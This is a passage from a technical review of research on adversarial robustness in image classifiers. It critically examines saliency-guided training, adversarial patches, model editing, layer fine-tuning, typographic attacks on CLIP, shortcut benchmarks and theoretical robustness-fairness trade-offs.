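The 37% must mean percentage points, because EGAT more than doubles every competitor's average. It could be the lead over DRE or IGR on VLCS (36.9 points in both cases) or the lead over IGN on all eight sets (36.8 points). Either way, none of the seven competing methods is plain PGD adversarial training, the most important baseline for a claim about robustness. The 16% is also hard to interpret, because its baseline is unclear. Ten PGD steps per update would make training many times slower than ordinary training, so the comparison was presumably with something else.

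The most informative row of the table is the last, from Chen and colleagues' own ablation. Removing the guidance term raised adversarial accuracy on five of the eight sets, left it unchanged on one and lowered it on two. The robustness therefore comes from the other terms, but saliency may still contribute, because the version without guidance still keeps the saliency map stable under attack. Testing a version with neither the guidance nor the stability would settle whether saliency helps at all.

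The attack may also be weak. On the Caltech101 part of VLCS, a normally trained network kept 38.51% accuracy under it, although a strong attack usually reduces such a network's accuracy to nearly zero. EGAT kept 98.23%, only 1.4 points below its clean accuracy. With larger attack budgets on the wildlife pictures, EGAT's accuracy under PGD fell to between 10% and 20%.

A better guide map helps with unfamiliar photographs. Networks trained on Caltech101 and tested on another dataset, VOC2007, had a clean accuracy of 46.59% with the greyscale guide and 56.80% with one drawn by people. (The caption gives VOC2007 as the training set, but the figures match the Caltech101 results elsewhere in the paper.) Adding heavy noise to the greyscale guide reduced accuracy to 40.96%. These tests did not include an attack, so they support using the guide map to handle new kinds of picture rather than as a defence.

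### Patterns a person can recognise

Saliency maps show which parts of an image affect a classifier's output, but not what it recognises there. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) designed attacks that give some idea of what it recognises. The attacks adjust the internal values of BigGAN, a network that generates images, instead of optimising pixels directly, until it produces a patch that makes an ImageNet classifier predict a particular wrong class. The optimisation runs over many source images, positions and distortions, so the patch has to work in general. The patch may cover a sixteenth of the image and is plainly visible, so it exceeds the usual limits on perturbation size.

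The generator tends to produce natural shapes, so a person can often describe the result. Patches that made a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies contained coloured circles. Casper and colleagues guessed that other colourful round objects would work too, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network's prediction changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

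This is a stricter check than looking at a heatmap, because the explanation has to predict a new mistake. It is still a proof of concept. For most of the class pairs shown, up to ten natural objects were tried, and the published examples are the six images out of fifty on which the object worked best.

The patterns also work to some extent in the physical world. Casper and colleagues printed the ten strongest of 100 patches and photographed each beside nine household objects. The network's confidence in the intended wrong class averaged 31% but varied widely.

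To make the network resist the attacks, they next trained it to tell apart five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers. For each pair, they made sets of 1,024 images, half of them attacked. Accuracy rose by 42 percentage points on average. The gain was 60 points for patches, 32 for attacks that replace a region inside the generator, and 33 for attacks that alter some of its channels.

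These accuracies probably cover only the attacked images, though this is not entirely clear. The largest gain, 69 points, implies an accuracy of at most 31% before training, but half of the images had no perturbation, and the network should have classified most of those correctly.

A two-class test is also easier, because the attacker has only one wrong class to aim for, whereas someone attacking a lion image in the full classifier could aim for any of 999. The training images contain a shortcut too. Casper and colleagues included attacked images of both classes so that the presence of a patch alone would not reveal the answer. But each patch is designed to look like evidence for the other class, so the network could learn to take a tiger-like patch as a sign of a lion, and vice versa. It would then fail on patches with patterns it had not seen.

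Even learning to ignore patches completely would not protect a network from ordinary adversarial examples, because these change every pixel slightly instead of altering one region. Casper and colleagues note that training on one kind of attack does not guarantee robustness to others. They reasonably expect broader sets of attacks to help, but they did not test the retrained networks against a new attack made for them or an attack of a different kind. Such findings could also be used to remove a learned association by editing the weights.

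### Do clearer explanations make a network robust?

Longwei Wang and colleagues argue most directly that interpretability and robustness reinforce each other, because a network that relies on meaningful features gives an attacker less to exploit. There is good support for the claim that robustness improves interpretability. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training led networks to use shapes that match human perception. Casper and colleagues found that their patches were easier to interpret when an adversarially trained classifier helped to shape them.

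The other half, that improving the explanation improves robustness, is harder to defend because robustness depends on the size of the gradient relative to the gap between class scores, and a saliency map mostly shows the gradient's pattern. If a network's gradient becomes ten times larger everywhere while the gap stays the same, a gradient map rescaled for display looks identical, but an attacker needs a perturbation only a tenth as large.

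In 2019, Noack and colleagues trained networks to have interpretable gradients and found that robustness improved. This result is the best evidence that making a network more interpretable also makes it more robust. But they traced the improvement to two causes, a more selective use of features and a general suppression of the gradient, and suppressing the gradient could improve robustness without making any explanation clearer.

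Chen and colleagues' ablation contains examples of the two coming apart. They measured explanations in two ways. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the true class's probability when the highlighted region is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only that region remains, so lower is better. For one wildlife camera, Location 46, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
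|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.61% | 43.43 | 15.02 |
| With guidance, no adversarial term | 4.35% | 49.52 | 8.84 |
| With the adversarial term, no guidance | 42.82% | 37.73 | 33.12 |
| Full EGAT | 42.40% | 58.44 | 52.12 |

Guidance alone improved both measures of explanation but left the network with almost no robustness to attack. The adversarial term made the network far more robust but worsened both measures. IGN, which also trains on attributions, likewise produced better explanations than ordinary training at this location, but its accuracy under attack was 3.50%. Elsewhere, explanations and robustness sometimes improve together. On LabelMe, one of the VLCS datasets, the network trained with the adversarial term and no guidance was much more robust than the one trained with guidance alone, and had better explanations by both measures.

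Chen and colleagues interpret their ablation as a trade-off in which guidance slightly reduces robustness but improves explanations. Over all eight sets, the improvement in explanations is uncertain. Adding guidance to adversarial training improved comprehensiveness on four sets and sufficiency on only two.

They also offer a proof that EGAT's predictions change less than those of standard adversarial training when the background changes. The proof treats the explanation as the network's input gradient, but the experiments use Grad-CAM, which is computed from the last convolutional layer. The proof also assumes that the penalties reduce the network's sensitivity to the background, which is the point in dispute.

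Explanations may still be useful for choosing what to change. In Kulkarni and Weng's channel masking experiments, masking ranked channels worked better than masking random ones. None of the three saliency-guided training methods has passed the equivalent test, which compares the method with the same training using an uninformative map.

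## Editing and partial fine-tuning: does a local correction carry over?

Most of the training methods described so far let every weight change, which makes it hard to trace a gain to the weak point they target. Other researchers start from a trained network and change only one layer, a few attention heads or a small share of the weights. They can then check whether a correction made with one class or a few images also works on others, and what it damages.

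### Making a network treat snow as road

In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) wanted an ImageNet classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took a picture of a police van, made a copy in which snow replaced the road, and altered one layer so that its output for the snow matched its original output for the road.

The method comes from earlier work by Bau and colleagues on image generators. At each position in the image, a layer receives a vector of channel values, called the key $k$, and produces another vector, the value $v$. For the edit, the keys $k^*$ come from the snowy copy just before the layer, and the values $v^*$ come from the original picture just after it. The new weights $W'$ solve

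$$\min_\Lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \big\lVert v^*_{ij} - f(k^*_{ij};W')\big\rVert \quad\text{with}\quad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^\top$$

where $f$ is the layer, $d$ is the main direction of the snow keys, and $C$ records how strongly other images use each direction. Only the vector $\Lambda$ is free, so the change to the weight matrix has rank one. If the layer is linear, its output for a key $k$ shifts by $\Lambda$ times the number $d^\top C^{-1}k$.

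In an example with two channels, suppose other images use the first one heavily, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, the number is 0.73 for the snow key and 0.15 for the key $(1, 0)$, which is common in other images. The common key therefore shifts about a fifth as much as the snow key, compared with 60% as much without $C$.

Santurkar and colleagues tested the edited VGG16 on Flickr photographs of seven other classes on snow, including fire trucks, school buses and motor scooters. The edit reduced errors in several classes. Fine-tuning on the same single example did not help, whether they retrained only the edited layer or all the later layers as well. They had about 20 photographs per class and only nine of traffic lights, so the results for individual classes are rough. On 246 ordinary ImageNet test images that contain snow, accuracy fell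 from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three images. They caution that such an edit would be a mistake if the model could recognise some classes only by their snow.

For a larger test, they built a pipeline that finds an object or surface in many images and restyles it, for instance by giving vehicles wooden wheels. It also locates weak points. For example, restyling grass lowered a VGG16's accuracy on croquet balls by 25% but did not change its accuracy on collies.

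They then made each edit with examples from one randomly chosen class and measured the share of restyling errors it corrected in other classes. If restyling causes 50 errors and 40 remain after the edit, the score is 20%. With only three examples, edits often scored above 20% on other classes and also worked on textures absent from the examples. Fine-tuning corrected many errors in the class it was trained on, but in other classes it usually caused more errors than it fixed.

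This is likely because fine-tuning uses class labels. A network trained on a few wooden-wheeled cars can lower its loss just by predicting "car" more often, which doesn't help it recognise scooters. The edit uses no labels and changes how the network represents the wheel, so any class that depends on wheels can benefit.

However, the edits relied on more data than the three example images. Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer and the optimisation settings using 30% of the other restyled images, including images from the classes they wanted to help. Fine-tuning had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but a developer with only three images would probably gain less. Santurkar and colleagues also rejected settings that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25%, which still allows 125 additional errors on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Nobody had optimised the snow or the wooden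 wheels to fool the network, so success on these images is not evidence of robustness to PGD.

### Correcting a few adversarial examples

Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, tried a small correction on ordinary adversarial examples. They took 10 to 50 attacked training images that a network misclassifies and looked for the smallest weight change that corrects them:

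$$\min_w \lVert w-\hat w\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{with}\quad f_y(\tilde x;w)\ge f_j(\tilde x;w)+\delta \;\text{ for all } j\neq y,\qquad \ell(w)\le\ell(\hat w)$$

Here $\hat w$ are the original weights, $\tilde x$ is an attacked image of class $y$, $f_j$ is the score of class $j$, $\delta$ is a tiny constant and $\ell$ is the loss on clean training images. No known method solves this problem exactly for a realistic network. Zhao and Kronqvist replace each condition with a straight-line approximation, solve the easier problem, add new approximations at the solution and repeat for up to 20 rounds. They then choose the candidate that best balances the corrections against the training loss. For their CIFAR-10 network, a small ResNet-8, they kept 80% of the weights in each layer fixed.

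The table shows accuracy on the test images before and after, for the setting with the best PGD result:

| Network | Images corrected | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 10 | 98.55 → 98.46% | 4.02 → 45.87% |
| Small network, MNIST | 50 | 98.55 → 98.46% | 4.02 → 65.94% |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82.79 → 82.20% | 30.50 → 36.36% |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 40 | 82.79 → 82.18% | 30.50 → 43.86% |

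The correction carries over to thousands of images that were not used to make it. Simply adding 50 attacked images to the ResNet-8's training data raised PGD accuracy by only 2.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by more than seven points, so how the method uses the images matters.

But the CIFAR-10 attack was very weak. It took only three steps and left the undefended original network with 30.5% accuracy, where a strong attack would leave almost none. After the correction, accuracy was slightly higher under the three-step attack (43.86%) than under a single-step one (42.35%), which can be a sign of gradient masking. The MNIST attack took 50 steps but used a perturbation budget of 0.1, a third of the usual one for that dataset.

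Zhao and Kronqvist also prove that correcting a finite number of adversarial examples could in principle make a network fully robust on its training images, because each correction also protects a small region around the example. They concede that this may require too many examples to be computationally feasible. Correcting even 10 to 50 examples in the ResNet-8 took 19 to 30 hours on a laptop.

### Retuning the layer that matters least

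A developer can also look for the opposite of a weak point, a layer that can change without making the network less robust. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, use such a layer to recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. Their method, RiFT, scores each layer $i$ by its module robust criticality (MRC):

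$$\mathrm{MRC}_i = \max_{\lVert\Delta\theta_i\rVert\,\le\,\epsilon\lVert\theta_i\rVert} R(\theta+\Delta\theta_i) - R(\theta)$$

$R$ is the loss on attacked images, and $\Delta\theta_i$ is a change to the weights of layer $i$ alone, limited to a tenth of their norm. The score is the largest increase in $R$ that such a change can cause. To estimate it, Zhu and colleagues generate PGD examples once, then adjust the layer's weights over ten passes to maximise the loss.

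The effect of changing a layer depended on which layer it was. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a change to one convolution in the last block raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53 points, almost to zero. A change to a convolution in the second block raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points.

RiFT freezes everything except the layer with the lowest score and trains that layer on clean images for ten epochs. It then blends the old weights with the new ones, trying proportions in steps of 5%, and keeps the blend with the best clean accuracy among those that lose at most 0.1 points of robust accuracy. The best blends usually contained 60% to 90% of the new weights. Averages over three runs include these:

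| Network and dataset | Clean | Corrupted images | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.46 → 83.44% | 73.56 → 75.69% | 53.63 → 53.65% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.41 → 87.89% | 78.75 → 79.31% | 55.40 → 55.41% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 57.10 → 58.74% | 46.43 → 48.06% | 30.15 → 30.17% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 62.35 → 64.56% | 50.61 → 52.69% | 31.66 → 31.64% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Tiny ImageNet | 52.78 → 55.31% | 31.81 → 33.86% | 26.07 → 26.17% |

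The corrupted images have 15 kinds of artificial noise, blur, weather and digital distortion. Accuracy on them rises by about as much as accuracy on clean images, so the networks seem to have become more accurate in general rather than better at handling corruption. With other training methods on CIFAR-10, the gain on clean images was often smaller, between 0.3 and 0.4 points for TRADES, MART and adversarial weight perturbation.

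Robust accuracy stays nearly constant largely because the selection rule rejects any blend that loses more than 0.1 points of it. Zhu and colleagues measured robust accuracy only with PGD-10, and they used test accuracy to choose both the adversarially trained network and the fine-tuned weights. A blend chosen for keeping its accuracy under PGD-10, a weak attack, may still have lost robustness under AutoAttack.

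Their test of whether the choice of layer matters has a similar problem. It compares retraining different parts of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Part retrained | Clean | Corrupted images | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 73.56% | 53.63% |
| The whole network | 83.56% | 75.48% | 52.66% |
| Only the final layer | 83.35% | 75.16% | 52.75% |
| A critical layer | 83.36% | 75.42% | 52.48% |
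| Least critical layer | 83.44% | 75.69% | 53.65% |
| Two least critical layers | 83.41% | 75.61% | 52.47% |

Clean accuracy hardly depends on which part Zhu and colleagues retrained, while retraining the least critical layer keeps about one point more robust accuracy than any alternative. But the row for that layer is identical to their main result, for which they chose a blend that preserved robustness. The other rows lose about a point of robust accuracy, so they apparently did not apply the same criterion there. A fairer test would apply it to every row and compare clean accuracy. Their plots of the blends do favour the least critical layer on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 retraining a critical layer could also improve both clean and robust accuracy.

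They also guarantee that retraining a layer within the permitted range cannot raise the robust loss by more than its MRC, because the MRC is defined as the increase caused by the worst change in that range. In practice, though, the search for that change uses ten passes with stored adversarial examples and may miss it, and RiFT does not keep the retraining within the range. The score can therefore help choose a layer, but it does not limit how much retraining that layer can raise the robust loss.

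### Removing the response to written text

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. One of its weak points is that it also reacts to words inside the picture. If someone sticks a piece of paper reading "iPod" on a mug, CLIP may classify the mug as an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

Santurkar and colleagues used their editing method to make a CLIP network treat the word "iPod" as a blank area. The edit corrected every error on their photographs of six household objects with a handwritten "iPod" label. It worked equally well when the only example used for the edit was an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the word typed on it, so the correction carried over to new objects and from type to handwriting. Retraining the later layers also corrected many errors but had side effects, such as linking the word "iPod" to the class used for training. However,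 all the labels had the same word, and an attacker can write a different one.

Removing the parts of a network that respond to text in general would avoid that limitation. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which describes in words what a neuron responds to. It collects the image regions that activate the neuron and searches for the description with the highest mutual information with them, which favours descriptions that fit these regions much better than they fit images in general. The researchers then deleted neurons sensitive to text that happened to appear with particular classes in the training data, and report that this made the classifier more robust.

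*Dyslexify* (2025) applies the idea to CLIP's transformer networks. These divide an image into patches, and attention heads carry information from the patches to a separate vector, the class token, which CLIP compares with the class names. To find where information about written words enters the token, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the token at every layer. In all the model sizes tested, this information appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers. The attention layers added it, and the layers between them removed or obscured it. Dyslexify therefore suppresses what selected heads add to the class token and leaves the other calculations unchanged.

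*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also mutes a fixed set of heads. These heads responded to scrambled letters much as they did to real words, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.79 in two comparisons. They seem to detect the look of writing rather than its meaning, so changing the word or the font should not get around the defence. Handwriting, strongly warped letters and very faint text might, but the researchers did not test these. An attack could also work through the heads that remain active. The defence may also do real harm on tasks where CLIP has to read a sign or a label, and the researchers left that loss for later work.

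A defence that removes nothing provides a useful comparison. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) adds a learned vector to the text prompt and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. A version with the vector at the beginning of the prompt gave these results:

| | Ordinary images, average of ten datasets | Synthetic text attacks | Real text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.55% | 34.59% | 46.82% |
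| With the prefix | 60.50% | 44.13% | 63.11% |

The prefix raises accuracy under attack by 9.5 and 16.3 points and lowers it by about one point on ordinary images. A method that removes heads should do at least as well on the same images, and its evaluation should also measure how well the network can still read text.

### When one misleading cue replaces another

A network that stops relying on one misleading cue may start relying more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built two benchmarks to test for this. In one, UrbanCars, a classifier must distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image also has an urban or country background and, beside the car, an urban or country object such as a fireplug or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car type in 95% of images, independently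 of each other. The training set has 8,000 images, according to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), so only about 20 show a car with both cues mismatched.

The test images contain every combination equally often. Li and colleagues first compute accuracy with the combinations weighted as in training, then measure how far it falls when the background, the object or both conflict with the car. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports these measures for ResNet-50 networks, averaged over three runs:

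| Method | Accuracy, weighted as in training | Change, background wrong | Change, object wrong | Change, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5% | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 |
| Sebra | 91.9% | −3.8 | −14.8 | −23.2 |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3% | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 |
| Peel | 97.3% | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 |

After ordinary training, the network is right only 37% of the time when both cues are wrong, compared with 50% for guessing between two classes. This means it often follows the surroundings rather than the car. A test with only one wrong cue largely misses this, because the other cue still points to the right answer.

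With Sebra, a method for removing such shortcuts, the network depends less on the background but more on the object, which is the pattern that Li and colleagues warn about. The increased dependence on the object is uncertain, because the object figure has a standard deviation of 8.0 points across the three runs and the test set has only 500 images. ShortcutProbe and Peel reduce all three gaps, so the trade-off is avoidable at least on this dataset. Peel's own developers reported its result, using a version that starts from a hand-made list.

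The second benchmark concerns a cue that Li and colleagues discovered in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation pictures do. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation image, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. CLIP networks also showed the effect, with accuracy on cartons rising by 12 to 16 points.

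They also tested a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures, a common way to make a network rely less on texture. The watermark raised its carton accuracy by 52 points, compared with 40 without this training, which suggests that it relied on the watermark more. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is six images. The watermark also lowered this network's overall accuracy by less, 17.3 points compared with 26.7, although its clean accuracy was only 60.1%. The two measures therefore conflict on whether reliance on the watermark grew. CutMix, which trains on images assembled from pieces of others, reduced both effects, to 22 and 14.8 points.

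In their wider comparison, Li and colleagues found that even methods designed to remove shortcuts often weakened one shortcut while strengthening others. Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains with a separate image alteration for each known cue. It doesn't need individual images to be labelled with their cues, but the developer must know which cues to alter.

*MiMu* (2025) points out that UrbanCars images are all composites, with the added objects always in the same position and at the same size. The study instead trained models on ImageNet-9, a set of natural images, then replaced the backgrounds and added watermarks. The models relied heavily on the background and little on the watermark. The paper assumes that performance with several cues often lies between the levels for each cue alone. How strongly cues compete therefore probably depends on the dataset. A developer who edits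 a network to ignore snow, for example, should also test what happens when other parts of the scene change.

### From one kind of perturbation to another

The same problem arises when attacks are subject to different limits. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied the trade-offs in making a network withstand several kinds of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares its networks with Tramèr and Boneh's on CIFAR-10, using an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 2000/255.

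The L-infinity attacker may change all 3,072 colour values by up to 4 steps each, a total of 12,288 steps. The L1 attacker has only 2,000 steps in total but can distribute them freely, which is enough to raise seven colour values from zero to full brightness. Training against small changes across the whole image therefore doesn't expose a network to large changes in a few values.

Separate scores for the two attacks can also mislead. A network that withstands each attack on half of the test images might withstand both on that same half, or both on none of the images. Counting only the images on which the network withstands both attacks avoids this, and AutoAttack does the same with its four attacks. The 2019 comparison adds that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from new random points, so their networks' robust accuracy might be lower under a more thorough test.

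The targeted fixes have had little testing of this kind. The individual training budgets of Fakorede, Atsague and Tian improved L-infinity and L2 scores on CIFAR-10, but the two were measured separately. Zhu and colleagues tested RiFT on corrupted images and against an L-infinity attack, but not against L1 or L2 attacks. A layer that matters little for L-infinity robustness may matter more for L1 or L2 robustness, and recomputing the MRC with L1 or L2 examples would show whether it does.

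## Theory and analysis: when strengthening one part weakens another

Training that favours the weakest class usually lowers average robust accuracy. Even a model with two classes and one feature shows this trade-off. Suppose class A's values follow a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, and class B's follow one with mean +1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier labels values below a threshold "A" and values above it "B", and an attacker can shift any value by 0.3.

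The attacker shifts A to the right, which in effect moves its mean to −0.7. With the threshold at 0, that is 1.4 standard deviations away, and 8.1% of A ends up on the wrong side. The mean of B is in effect 0.7, only 0.7 standard deviations from the threshold, so its error is 24.2%. Moving the threshold to the left helps B and hurts A:

| Threshold | Robust error, A | Robust error, B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
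| 0 | 8.1% | 24.2% | 16.1% |
| −0.1 | 11.5% | 21.2% | 16.3% |
| −0.2 | 15.9% | 18.4% | 17.1% |
| −0.23 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

At a threshold of −0.2, accuracy on the worst class has risen by almost six points and average accuracy has fallen by one. No threshold gets the worst class's error below 17.5%, because any further move makes A the worst class. The first step barely raises the average error, which is nearly flat around its minimum. That may be why light class weighting reduced average accuracy so little on CIFAR-10.

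### Why adversarial training favours the easy class

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, the paper that introduced FRL. They assume two equally common classes in $d$ dimensions, centred at $-\eta$ and $+\eta$ in every coordinate. The first class has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the second $K\sigma$, with $K > 1$, so the second is more spread out and harder to classify. They consider only linear classifiers and an L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$ smaller than $\eta$.

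Their theorems compare the classifier that minimises average clean error with the one that minimises average robust error. Both make more clean errors on the spread-out class than on the compact class. The robust classifier makes more clean errors than the ordinary one on the spread-out class and fewer on the compact class.

The proof first shows that the best classifier gives every coordinate the same weight, because all coordinates are alike. Only the constant $b$ is left to choose, and the classifier picks the spread-out class when $\sum_i x_i + b > 0$. Setting the derivative of the average error to zero gives

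$$b = g(\eta) = \frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d\eta - K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2}+\frac{2\log K}{K^2-1}\,d\sigma^2}$$

An attack moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ towards the other class. Minimising robust error is therefore the same as minimising ordinary error on classes centred at $\pm(\eta-\varepsilon)$, and the best constant becomes $g(\eta-\varepsilon)$. Since $g$ is increasing, this constant is smaller than $g(\eta)$, so the boundary moves towards the spread-out class.

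In the example, $d=1$, $\eta=1$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $K=2$. The best threshold is −0.17 without an attack and −0.01 with one. Moving the threshold from −0.17 to −0.01 lowers class A's clean error from 4.8% to 2.4% and raises class B's from 12.1% to 15.6%, while the average rises only from 8.5% to 9.0%. The gap between the classes therefore comes mainly from the boundary's new position, not from a general loss of accuracy.

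Xu and colleagues had seen a similar gap in a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Error | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Clean, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| PGD-20, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD-20, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

The same pattern appeared on SVHN, with L2 attacks, and with randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that adversarial training multiplied the variance between classes by 28 and the largest gap by 5. These are nearly the same finding, because variance is a squared quantity and the square root of 28 is about 5.3.

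The gap in clean error between cats and cars clearly grew in percentage points after adversarial training, but not in proportion. Cats had 6.3 times the clean error of cars before training and 5.7 times afterwards.

The network's results also differ from the theorem in two ways. Adversarial training raised the clean error of all ten classes, when it should have lowered that of the easy ones. It made even cats more robust, whereas in the two-class example the threshold chosen for robustness raises the robust error of B from 19.2% to 23.8%.

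### Larger training budgets

Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, asked what happens as the training budget grows. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with four budgets and tested it with FGSM at 16/255:

| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average over ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.89% |
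| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.74% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.26% |

Average accuracy rises by 12 points while cats and deer each lose about four points. These losses are stronger evidence of a trade-off than the variance between classes, Ma and colleagues' main measure, because classes cannot differ much when average accuracy is close to zero. Under PGD-20, for instance, the average rose from 3.3% to 23.9% and the standard deviation between classes rose from about 2.6 to 12.4 points, so the spread fell relative to the average.

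Their theorem uses a Gaussian model like that of Xu and colleagues but lets the classes differ in frequency. For a fixed test attack, the variance of robust accuracy between the classes rises with the training budget, provided that budget is no larger than the test budget. In the example, with a test attack of 0.3, raising the training budget from 0 to 0.3 widens the gap between the classes' robust errors from 4.8 to 15.4 points. The proof again tracks the boundary as the effective class centres move closer together.

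Ma and colleagues also explain the effect with a simpler case, in which both classes have the same spread. That case depends on a positive constant, which they don't explain in the main text. The constant must reflect unequal class frequencies, because with equal spreads and frequencies the best boundary is halfway between the centres whatever the budget. CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, so only the case with unequal spreads can explain its gap.

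Class imbalance can matter on other datasets. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives optimal robust classifiers for Gaussian models with two and three classes of unequal frequency. Its proofs use the fact that, of all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, one with a flat boundary gains the least probability when an attacker extends it by a fixed distance.

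*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) argues that fairness and robustness are at odds, and they conflict in the two-class example when clean accuracy is equalised. A threshold of −0.33 gives both classes a clean error of 9.1%, but under attack the error of A is 23.2% and the average error is 19.1%, three points higher than at the best threshold. A defender therefore has to choose whether to equalise clean accuracy or accuracy under attack.

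### What a deep network can do that the model cannot

In the Gaussian model, adversarial training can only move the boundary, so making one class more robust makes the other less robust. A deep network can also change the features it uses to separate the classes. Suppose it learned a feature that moved the mean of A from −1 to −1.5 but left the spread of A, the distribution of B and the 0.3 limit on the attack unchanged. At the best threshold, the robust error would fall from 8.4% to 5.4% for A and from 23.8% to 13.7% for B.

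The distance between classes matters as well as the spread within them, and *DAFA* (2024) measures both in a network trained with TRADES. Ten classes also have many boundaries between them, and a model with a single boundary can't represent two weak classes improving together. Zhi and colleagues found such an improvement with CODAT, which raised robust accuracy for both cats and deer, with slight losses in some strong classes.

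Ma and colleagues' results suggest that some of the unevenness can be avoided without lowering average accuracy. They add the variance of the class losses to the training loss. For a ResNet-18 trained with a perturbation budget of 16/255, this lowered the standard deviation of class accuracies under PGD-20 from about 11.3 to 10.3 points, while average accuracy rose from 22.50% to 22.79%. The change is small, and they report no repeated runs.

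Non-linearity alone doesn't remove the effect. Xu and colleagues trained a small non-linear network on two-dimensional Gaussian data and saw the same shift towards the spread-out class. Their theorem still explains well why minimising an average neglects a hard class, but it doesn't set a limit on how robust that class can become.

### When a network concentrates its work

The same question arises for channels, since a defence that silences some of them leaves the network more dependent on the rest. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, analyse what this dependence does to an attack. They call a list of numbers $\theta$ compressible if keeping only its $k$ largest entries, $\theta_k$, loses little:

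$$\frac{\lVert\theta-\theta_k\rVert_q}{\lVert\theta\rVert_q}\le\epsilon$$

They apply this definition to the sizes of a layer's filters and to its singular values, the factors by which the layer stretches its input along perpendicular directions. When a few singular values dominate, the layer stretches its input mostly along a few directions.

A layer with four singular values all equal to 1 doesn't enlarge any perturbation. Another layer has singular values of 1.9, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.36. The squares add up to about 4 in both cases, so the two layers scale random noise by about the same amount on average. But an attacker chooses the perturbation, and one along the second layer's first singular direction grows by a factor of 1.9.

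Barsbey and colleagues prove a bound on this largest factor for a layer of width $h$:

$$\lVert W\rVert_2 \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\lVert W\rVert_F$$

Here $\lVert W\rVert_F$ is the overall size of the weights and $\beta$ measures how unequal the $k$ dominant values are. The bound is exactly 1 for the even layer, with $k=4$, and 2.55 for the concentrated layer, with $k=1$. Multiplying such bounds over the layers, with a correction for how well the sensitive directions of neighbouring layers line up, gives an upper limit on how much an attack can raise the network's loss.

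A higher upper bound does not necessarily mean a network is more vulnerable, so the experiments matter more. In a small network on MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues kept the overall weight size fixed and used a penalty to concentrate the singular values. Adversarial accuracy fell sharply, and the perturbations lined up more closely with the dominant directions. Robustness also fell in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in transformers, and in networks trained on batches that were half adversarial examples.

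Concentration also made it easier to find a single perturbation that fools the network on many images. Increasing the size of the weights alone made ordinary attacks stronger but didn't make such a perturbation easier to find. This difference is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because an attacker can use a direction built into the weights whatever the image shows.

### Should a defence suppress channels?

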